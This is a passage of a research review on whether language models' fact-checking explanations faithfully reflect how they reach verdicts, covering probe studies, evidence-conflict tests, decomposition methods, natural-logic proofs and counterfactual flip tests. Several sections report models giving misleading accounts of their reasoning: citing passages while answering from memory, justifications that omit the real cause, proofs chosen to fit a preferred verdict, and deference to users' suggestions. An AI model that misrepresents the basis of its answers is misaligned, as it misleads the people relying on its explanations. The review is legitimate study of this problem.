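Ananthula and Kumarappan's swap results contradict their conclusion that the probes with access to the claim scored well by exploiting its wording instead of processing the evidence. The swap did not change the claim's wording, so a probe that relied on the wording alone would have kept the old label, and these probes almost never did.

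A simpler explanation is that the evidence comes before the claim. These models process text from left to right, so activations over the claim can reflect the evidence, but not the reverse. The evidence-only probe had to guess whether a passage supported a claim without any information about the claim, so 44% is unsurprising.

The 99.0% score is also suspiciously high for such a small model. Much larger Qwen models scored about 95% on FEVER in Roy Dipta and Ferraro's tests, so Ananthula and Kumarappan's examples may contain a shortcut.

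The FEVER experiment can't show whether written justifications are faithful because it doesn't involve any. In another experiment by the same researchers, a model labelled a sorting program correctly, including its running time, but wrote an explanation describing a program that adds up a list. A probe could recover the correct labels from the model's activations, so the information was present but missing from the explanation. However, the researchers had trained the model on code paired with mismatched explanations, which partly explains why it wrote one.

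### When the evidence contradicts what a model learned

A harder test gives a model evidence that conflicts with its training. Suppose a passage falsely states that Orwell won the 1961 prize. A model that relies only on the passage will accept the Orwell claim, while one that relies on its training will reject it. Rejecting it is better for a fact-checker, but the justification should then state that the verdict contradicts the supplied evidence.

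Sun, Shang and colleagues ran this test on seven models in June (*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, 2026). They first asked each model about a claim several times without evidence, and counted the model as confident if it always gave the same verdict. If the verdict was right, they supplied false evidence that GPT-4o had written by altering the real evidence. If the verdict was wrong, they supplied the real evidence. The last two columns cover only the confident verdicts.

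| Model | Right without evidence | Kept a right verdict despite false evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict after real evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 64.2% | 71.7% | 40.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 60.0% | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Phi-4 | 42.3% | 49.4% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.7% | 50.6% | 29.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.7% | 71.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 40.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 61.3% | 30.0% | 30.8% |

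All seven models kept most of their confident errors even when given the real evidence, and GPT-4o-mini kept three quarters. For these errors, a justification stating that the verdict follows from the evidence would be wrong. It might also be unfaithful, although the model could instead have misread the evidence and accurately reported its misreading. Sun and colleagues recorded only verdicts, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities.

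Sun and colleagues describe GPT-4o-mini, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B as "stubborn". That label doesn't suit GPT-4o-mini, which changed a correct verdict about 60% of the time when given false evidence. The model followed false evidence but not real evidence, possibly because GPT-4o wrote the false evidence specifically to create a conflict, whereas real evidence may settle a claim less directly. Mistral's results are also hard to interpret, because the model was right about only 14.7% of claims in a task with two possible answers, and was confident about only 6%.

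Confidence affected how often some models changed their verdicts. DeepSeek-v3 corrected 67.0% of its wrong verdicts when its earlier answers had varied, compared with 40.8% when they had all agreed. Averaging over all claims would hide this difference.

The researchers also used claims about events that happened after the models' training. Llama3-8B corrected 94.8% of its confident errors on these, far more than on the older claims. Sun and colleagues infer that models tend to accept new information more readily than they revise wrong beliefs. But every claim about a new event was true, so a model that answered "supported" whenever it received evidence would also score well. Gemini-2.5-flash and Phi-4 showed the opposite pattern, correcting fewer errors on new events than on older claims.

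Other experiments point to the same reliance on memory:

- In Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Llama 3.1 wrote supporting, refuting or neutral documents to guide a search. About half the evidence the system found was unique to each version, yet the final verdicts stayed stable. This could mean that the verdicts came from memory, or that each set of evidence was sufficient.
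- Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, removed the sentences a model had cited and asked again. GPT-4o-mini kept 45% of its original accuracy on FEVER, although other sentences may still have supported some of those verdicts.

Citations can conceal a model's reliance on memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) altered a value in every passage given to Qwen2.5-7B. In 35 cases, the model gave a value from memory but still cited a passage, and none of the cited passages contained that value. When the model used the passages, 96.5% of its cited claims matched the text.

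An entailment classifier, which many fact-checking pipelines use as a verifier, could not tell these two groups apart. Its AUC was 0.532, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and it gave the claims from memory higher scores on average. Searching each cited passage for the stated value would have exposed all 35. This search works for names and numbers, but not for justifications that depend on inference.

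None of these fact-checking experiments tested a current frontier model. The strongest models in Sun and colleagues' comparison were DeepSeek-v3 and Gemini-2.5-flash, both from earlier generations. Within the Llama 3 family, the 70-billion-parameter version had the best balance between accepting real evidence and resisting false evidence. It accepted real evidence much more often than the 8-billion-parameter version and also resisted false evidence better. The versions with 1 and 3 billion parameters resisted false evidence too, but Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models rigidly keeping to what they had learned in training, right or wrong. The improvement at 70 billion parameters gives some reason to expect better results from stronger models, but results from one family are weak evidence. They also don't show whether stronger models' justifications would report a conflict between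 the evidence and what the model had learned in training.

### Two faithfulness scores that disagree

Different faithfulness tests can give different results. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, August 2026) compares explanations by people, by the tested model and by other models. It adds the explanations to prompts as worked examples and measures whether accuracy improves. None of its six benchmarks is a fact-verification task. The closest, e-SNLI, tests entailment between pairs of sentences.

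They scored the models' own explanations in two ways. One score averages three checks:

- whether the explanation can answer questions generated from it;
- whether the model's answer changes when the explanation argues for another answer;
- whether the model recognises that information is missing after the removal of important words.

The other score uses only a version of the second check. An explanation counts as faithful if a small edit to it changes the model's answer to the intended new one.

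The two scores gave different results for about half of the explanations. Dhaini and colleagues sensibly take this as a warning against relying on a single measure, but their threshold accounts for some of the difference. They counted only the top quarter of explanations in each dataset as faithful on the averaged score. If three quarters counted as faithful on the other score, the results would have to differ for at least half of the explanations, however similar the two rankings were.

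Like Devasier's second test, both scores are limited because they measure whether a model follows an edited explanation, not whether the original explanation produced its answer. When a model had answered wrongly, Dhaini and colleagues gave it the correct label and had it write a new explanation, which can't describe how the model reached its original answer.

On e-SNLI, choosing the explanations with the highest faithfulness scores improved average accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points over choosing at random, so the scores were of little practical use for that task.

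### Models that judge summaries

In a related task, an irrelevant label can affect both a model's verdict and its explanation. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, May 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on choosing the better of two summaries, which in most experiments were paraphrases with the same content. The researchers labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older summarising program, then changed the labels.

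When the models first received swapped labels and then the correct ones, they reversed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, even though the summaries had not changed. Some reversals may have occurred only because the question was repeated with a correction, which could imply that the first answer was wrong. Repeating the question without new labels would have measured that effect.

Explanations also changed when the verdict didn't. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations written with and without labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their formula gives a distance that high only if the two texts' vectors point in largely opposite directions, which is unlikely for explanations of the same choice. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount. Either way, a change in wording is weak evidence of rationalisation,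 since a model can give the same reason in different words.

A more specific measure compared the explanations with descriptions of the two labels. A score below 0.5 means that more explanations resembled the disfavoured label than the favoured one. The models differed, with scores from about 0 to 0.43 and Mistral-7B highest, but these results don't establish that the explanations generally leaned towards the favoured label.

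The clearest improvement came from making the models record their evidence before choosing. Each model first wrote notes, with quotations, on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. It then had to score the summaries using only those notes, which it could not change, and derive its verdict from the scores. With this procedure, the models reversed their verdicts in only 5% to 22% of cases after seeing the correct labels.

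Part of the gain came from ties. Without labels, the models declared 82% to 94% of pairs equal under this procedure, compared with almost none when they judged directly. A tie is the right answer for paraphrases with the same content, but the equivalent on a true-or-false claim would be abstaining, which is right only when the evidence is insufficient. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals and describe stability under changed labels as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

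## Whether splitting the work makes explanations more faithful

Tapwal and colleagues got steadier verdicts by making the models score the summaries from notes they could no longer change, which limited what the final step could use. Sub-claim pipelines can impose similar limits. A verifier that receives only "George Orwell won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1961" and a passage has little else to influence its verdict. And if a program computes the overall verdict from the sub-claim results alone, a reader who has those results has everything the program used. The evidence for restricting what the verifier receives comes from question answering, and the evidence for computing the verdict with a program comes from a line of fact-checking systems built on logic.

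### One context or several

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, ran the founding experiment. They used one model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 each from HotpotQA, StrategyQA, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. The model reasoned in three ways:

- With chain of thought, it reasoned step by step and then answered.
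- With sub-questions in one context, it wrote and answered one sub-question after another, in a single text that began with the original question.
- With sub-questions in separate contexts, it listed the sub-questions, and a fresh call answered each one without seeing the original question. The model copied those answers into later sub-questions where needed. A last call read the original question and all the sub-answers, and chose the final answer.

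For the Orwell claim, the third method would use one call to find who wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and another to find when construction of the Wall began. It would make a third call only after those two, to check whether George Orwell won the literature prize in 1961.

| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
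| Answers changed by an inserted error | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Change in accuracy under biasing prompts (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Writing sub-questions alone made the final answer depend more on the reasoning text when someone inserted an error into it, but it didn't reduce bias. When the model answered all the sub-questions in a single context, biasing prompts lowered accuracy more than they did with chain of thought. Only answering them in separate contexts reduced the loss.

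The bias figures average two tests with very different results. In one, "A" was the correct option in every worked example in the prompt, which hardly affected accuracy with any of the three methods (−1.2, −2.8 and +2.1 points). In the other, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by 21.3 points with chain of thought, 29.1 with sub-questions in one context and 9.2 with separate contexts. Of the two biases, separate contexts therefore clearly reduced only the effect of the user's suggestion.

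In a single context, the model sees the suggestion while answering every sub-question. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that deference to a user develops during the reasoning rather than being fixed when the model reads the prompt, so the model would have many chances to start deferring. With separate contexts, the model sees the suggestion only when choosing the sub-questions and giving the final answer, so the remaining loss of 9.2 points probably arises in those steps.

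Training a fact-checking model to ignore suggestions may also make it less likely to accept corrections it needs, a problem that separate contexts avoid. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), removing a tiny set of weights made open models defer less to users, but also made them less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

The bias test measures how often a suggestion changes the answer, not whether the explanation mentions the suggestion. Radhakrishnan and colleagues never saw the model mention the suggestion in the samples they read. With separate contexts, the suggestion changed answers less often, but when it did change one, the explanation was still unfaithful.

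Accuracy also fell by 4.2 points compared with chain of thought. When an answer depends more on the sub-answers, their mistakes affect it more. Some sub-questions made no sense without the original question. Sometimes the sub-answers supported several options, and the model picked one without explaining why.

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment directly with newer models or with claims and evidence. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) tests splitting on later models, but it is about accuracy and abstaining when they don't know the answer, and its main experiments use human-verified splits. It adds that automatic splits are less reliable with weaker models, which many fact-checking pipelines use.

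In fact-checking, the claim can act as the suggestion, since it states the answer the system is supposed to test. AFEV shows its verifier the whole claim alongside each fact, so it lacks the isolation that worked here.

### A verdict computed from the explanation

The other approach makes the explanation the only input to the verdict. If a fixed program computes the verdict from the written explanation, the explanation cannot leave out anything the program used. Researchers call such explanations "faithful by construction". This property holds for the last step of an argument tree, the code that derives the Tribunal's verdicts, and ProgramFC's programs when they combine recorded results with fixed logical operations.

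*ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) applied the idea to whole claims using natural logic, which compares phrases directly instead of translating sentences into formulas. The ProoFVer system uses a language model to pair each phrase of the claim with a phrase from the evidence and label the relation between them. The definitions of these relations treat a phrase as the set of things it applies to. Here *x* is the evidence phrase, *y* the claim phrase and *U* the set of everything.

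| Relation | Definition | Evidence phrase | Claim phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | *x* = *y* | "writer" | "author" |
| Forward entailment | *x* ⊂ *y* | "novel" | "book" |
| Reverse entailment | *x* ⊃ *y* | "book" | "novel" |
| Negation | No overlap, and together they cover *U* | "not a novel" | "novel" |
| Alternation | No overlap, but they don't cover *U* | "poem" | "novel" |
| Independence | Any other case | "famous" | "novel" |

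(Natural logic has a seventh relation, cover, which ProoFVer treats as independence.)

A state machine then reads the relations in order, starting at "supported". It stays there after an equivalence or a forward entailment. A negation or an alternation moves it to "refuted", while a reverse entailment or an independence moves it to "not enough information", which it can never leave. From "refuted", an equivalence changes nothing, a negation moves it back to "supported", and a second alternation moves it to "not enough information".

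Suppose the claim is "The 1961 Nobel Prize in Literature went to George Orwell" and the evidence is "The 1961 Nobel Prize in Literature was awarded to Ivo Andrić".

| Claim phrase | Evidence phrase | Relation | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The 1961 Nobel Prize in Literature" | "The 1961 Nobel Prize in Literature" | Equivalence | Supported |
| "went to" | "was awarded to" | Equivalence | Supported |
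| "George Orwell" | "Ivo Andrić" | Alternation | Refuted |

The machine ends at "refuted", and anyone who runs it on the same three relations will get the same verdict. A reader who disputes a relation can change it and see whether the verdict changes.

This design didn't reduce ProoFVer's accuracy on FEVER. It labelled 79.47% of the test claims correctly, compared with 79.16% for a conventional classifier that used the same retriever. On Symmetric FEVER, a set designed to catch models that judge claims by their wording, it scored 81.7%, and the next best model scored 68.5%.

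A proof can also combine several sentences by inserting the entity that links them, so it could in principle connect the novel to Orwell and Orwell to the prize. On FEVER's development set, however, ProoFVer's accuracy was 67.5% on claims that needed several evidence sentences, compared with 81.6% on claims that needed at most one.

### Right verdicts from wrong proofs

A proof can be faithful and still be wrong. For example, one claim said that the television series *Psych* "is neither a drama nor comedy", but according to the evidence it is a comedy drama. ProoFVer assigned one negation to "neither" and another to "nor", so its verdict changed to "refuted" and then back to "supported". The proof does make this mistake easy to diagnose.

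A proof doesn't show why the language model chose each relation. FEVER has no human-written proofs, so Krishna and colleagues generated ProoFVer's training proofs automatically and discarded any sequence of relations that didn't lead to the known label. When ProoFVer checks a new claim, it could likewise favour a verdict first and then choose relations that lead to it.

*QA-NatVer* (Aly, Strong and Vlachos, 2023) reports signs of this. People checked the relations in proofs for 20 claims on which ProoFVer and the newer system, QA-NatVer, had reached the same verdict. Only 63.4% of ProoFVer's relations were correct, compared with 87.8% of QA-NatVer's, even though ProoFVer's verdicts were almost 10 points more accurate overall. When the two phrases being compared were identical, ProoFVer still chose a wrong relation about 16.3% of the time. Aly and colleagues suspect that it had learned shortcuts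 to the correct verdict. That would make its proofs post-hoc rationalisations in the ordinary sense, even though its verdicts always follow from them.

QA-NatVer prompts a language model with yes/no questions about one pair of phrases at a time, such as whether one paraphrases the other. With 32 training claims and a larger model, it reached 70.3% accuracy on FEVER, compared with 78.5% for ProoFVer after training on over 140,000 claims.

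However, QA-NatVer builds many possible proofs and chooses between them partly by the probability the model assigns to each proof's verdict, given the whole claim and all the evidence. In the version with the smaller model, removing that score lowered accuracy from 64.0% to 60.3%. The proof doesn't include the score, so a reader can't see that a direct judgement of the whole claim helped to select it.

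*Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos, 2024) presents Zero-NatVer, a system built on Llama 3 8B that needs no training proofs. It also depends on a step that takes the whole claim as input. That step pairs the phrases and often signals whether the evidence supports or refutes each one, which restricts the relations that the next step can choose. Without these signals, average accuracy fell by 6.8 points, the largest drop from removing any one component.

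Zero-NatVer was 60.3% accurate on HoVer, compared with 57.0% when the same model gave a verdict directly. But direct verdicts did better on average over Zero-NatVer's four English datasets, with 62.7% against 59.9%.

Isolating each step protects it from irrelevant influences but can also remove information it needs, which is a good reason to let some steps see more of the claim. In one of Strong and colleagues' examples, the phrase "was published before" is matched with the publication years of two books, and nobody can name the relation without knowing which book the claim puts first. Negation causes a similar problem. *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference* (2022) points out that the relation between "sports" and "table tennis" reverses after "not", because someone who doesn't like sports doesn't like table tennis either.

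### What remains opaque

A pipeline that computes its verdict with a program can be written as

*s*₁, …, *s*ₘ = *D*(*C*),  *E*ⱼ = *R*(*s*ⱼ),  *y*ⱼ = *V*(*s*ⱼ, *E*ⱼ),  *Y* = *f*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ),

where *D* splits the claim, *R* finds evidence, *V* judges each sub-claim and *f* is the aggregation rule. The guarantee covers only *f*. The other three usually involve trained models, and the trace records their outputs but not their reasons.

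Suppose the splitter produces sub-questions about who wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and whether that person ever won the literature prize, but none about the Wall. The trace shows the omission, so a careful reader could predict that this system would wrongly accept the claim about Sholokhov. This is an advantage over a single paragraph of justification, but the reader still can't tell whether the splitter always ignores dates or left this one out because it had learned that Orwell never won.

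The search step may have found two conflicting pages and kept only one. Unless the trace lists the rejected results, the reader will not know there was a conflict.

The verifier's judgements are still harder to interpret. Suppose it receives "George Orwell won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1961" with the page about Andrić, and answers "no" from memory without using the page. The trace pairs that "no" with the page, so a reader will assume that the verifier compared the names. The aggregation rule would still work correctly, but the explanation would still include a post-hoc rationalisation, for one sub-claim instead of the whole claim.

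Even a relation that looks obvious can be wrong. Eyvind Johnson and Harry Martinson shared the 1974 Nobel Prize in Literature. If the evidence is "The 1974 prize went to Eyvind Johnson" and the claim names Martinson instead, a system could reasonably assign an alternation because they are different people, and it would then refute a true claim using true evidence.

Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 works on formal methods and related material in *SoK*. They call a related failure a "confidently wrong certificate", which is a valid proof of something other than what the claim's author meant. They consider it worse than no certificate because it survives scrutiny that a verdict without a proof would not. They also found no criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth.

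If a language model gives the final verdict, *f* is opaque too. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the final model call in their method could ignore sub-answers that conflict with the model's bias. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, suggests that this is a practical problem. In one experiment, language models were given a result for each eligibility requirement, with a fixed policy already applied wherever the patient's record lacked the information. Their overall decisions matched the decision the policy required in only 71% to 81% of cases.

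With the Orwell claim, a disagreement of this kind could go unnoticed. A final model might answer "refuted" from memory without using the trace. Because the trace also points to "refuted", the answer would appear to be based on it.

### Whether small steps are easier to check

A defender of splitting can reply that opaque steps matter less when they are small. A reader who can check a list of laureates in a minute doesn't need to know how a verifier decided that Orwell didn't win in 1961.

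Some evidence supports this. When Aly and colleagues had three people judge each relation, all three agreed 84.8% of the time, so people can assess small steps fairly consistently. Those checks also exposed faults in ProoFVer that its verdict accuracy did not show. The clinical-trial researchers could likewise trace each of their system's 59 disagreements with one benchmark to a cause. The system had filled in missing information differently from the benchmark in 31 cases and had mistranslated the text in only 10.

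Those checkers were researchers or recruited annotators who went through the steps one by one. An ordinary reader would also have to check every step, because the steps aren't reliable enough to check only a few. In Akhter and colleagues' study, for example, Qwen3-14B gave many wrong "false" labels. Another model can't be relied on to do the checking either, since the Tribunal's auditor and the entailment classifier in *Cited but Unused* both made mistakes.

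Checking each step also can't reveal a sub-claim that the splitter left out, such as whether match-fixing ended the sumo wrestler's career.

The reply therefore holds for finding errors, provided someone checks, but finding errors doesn't establish faithfulness. A reader who confirms that Orwell didn't win in 1961 learns that the answer is right. To learn whether the verifier used the date, they would have to change something and run the system again.

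### Flipping a sub-claim result

The most direct test would be to change one result in the trace, rerun every later step, and compare the new verdict with the one the justification implies. Suppose a system rejects the Orwell claim with the justification "Ivo Andrić, not George Orwell, won the prize in 1961". This implies that the system checks who won in the relevant year. The table compares such a system with two others that could have produced the same sentence.

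| Change to the trace | Checks the year | Checks only whether the author ever won | Ignores the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author becomes Ivo Andrić | Supported | Supported | Refuted |
| Author becomes Mikhail Sholokhov | Refuted | Supported | Refuted |
| Year becomes 1962 | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Last answer becomes "yes" | Supported | Supported | Refuted |

The first two systems differ only in the Sholokhov row. The last row tests only the final step, and a pipeline that uses a fixed "and" rule will pass it automatically. Changes made earlier in the pipeline are informative because other models then have to respond to them.

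The test should include changes that ought to reverse the verdict and changes that ought not to. If *Y*ⱼ is the verdict after change *j* and *Ŷ*ⱼ is the verdict the justification implies, a suitable score is

½ [P(*Y*ⱼ = *Ŷ*ⱼ | the verdict should change) + P(*Y*ⱼ = *Ŷ*ⱼ | it should not)].

With only two labels, a system scores 0.5 if it never changes its verdict or always changes it. Someone who has seen only the claim, the justification and the proposed change should write down the prediction *Ŷ*ⱼ before the rerun. Repeating each run with no change would show how much the verdict varies by chance. Using invented people and companies, like Mira and Acme, would prevent the models from relying on memorized facts.

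To find out whether splitting is what helps, researchers could give the same model the same evidence in four set-ups:

1. a direct verdict with a justification written afterwards;
2. sub-questions in one context;
3. sub-questions in separate contexts, with a model giving the verdict;
4. sub-questions in separate contexts, with a program computing the verdict.

The first set-up has no sub-answers to flip, so the comparison also needs a change that can be made in all four, such as editing the passage that supplies one hop. If the third set-up scored higher than the second, that would show that isolation improves faithfulness in fact-checking. If the fourth scored higher than the third only in tests that flip the last answer, the program would have added nothing beyond its built-in guarantee.

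DecomposeRL's necessity reward comes close to this test, but its new verdicts come from a separate judge.

### The clinical-trial experiment

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (September 2026) reports the closest completed experiment. It used cases in which a language model had judged a patient ineligible for a trial and given its reasons. A second model edited the patient's record so that those reasons no longer applied, and a third checked that the edit was sensible and created no new obstacle to eligibility. The first model then judged the edited record. If its stated reasons had been the full explanation, it should have changed its decision to "eligible".

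| Method | Model | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, with a result for each requirement | GPT-4.1 | 65.0% |
| TrialGPT, which judges each requirement separately | GPT-4.1 | 61.1% |
| Chain of thought, with a result for each requirement | GPT-5 | 59.5% |
| Single prompt, asked to list every change needed | GPT-4.1 | 57.7% |
| Single prompt | GPT-4.1 | 48.9% |
| ZSPM, which lists a result for each requirement | GPT-4.1 | 26.6% |

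Even with the best method, about a third of the decisions stayed the same after the stated reasons were removed. Asking for every necessary change raised the score by only 8.8 points. Giving a result for each requirement was not consistently better than using a single prompt. With GPT-4.1, chain of thought and TrialGPT gave a result for each requirement and scored higher than the single prompts, but ZSPM also did so and scored far lower. These methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, but given ZSPM's low score, we shouldn't assume that itemised reasons are more faithful.

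Some of the failures come from bad edits, since a clinician judged only about 80% of a sample of edits valid. If that rate applied to chain of thought with GPT-4.1, and every invalid edit left the decision unchanged, chain of thought would still score only about 81% on the valid edits. A failure could also occur because the patient was ineligible for another reason that the model hadn't stated. The explanation would then be incomplete rather than false, but a patient who acted on it would still be turned away.

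The study's own system, VERDICT, uses language models to translate the trial's requirements and the patient's record into formulas. A solver then decides whether the patient is eligible and finds the smallest set of facts that would reverse the decision. By construction, changing those facts reverses the decision 100% of the time. VERDICT also made the most accurate decisions in the study. On one benchmark, using GPT-5-mini, its F1 was 0.828, compared with 0.776 for the best method that used only language models.

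The 100% applies to the formulas, not to the patient's record. If someone edits the record, a language model has to translate it again and may make a mistake. The main table of flip rates covers only the language-model methods, so it doesn't show how VERDICT performs when the test includes this translation.

Clinical trials are also an easier case for this design, because each one comes with a written list of requirements. A claim has no such list, so the splitter has to determine what the verdict should depend on. A fact-checking version of VERDICT could correctly compute the consequences of "Orwell won the prize in 1961", but its guarantee would not cover whether that was the right sub-claim to check.
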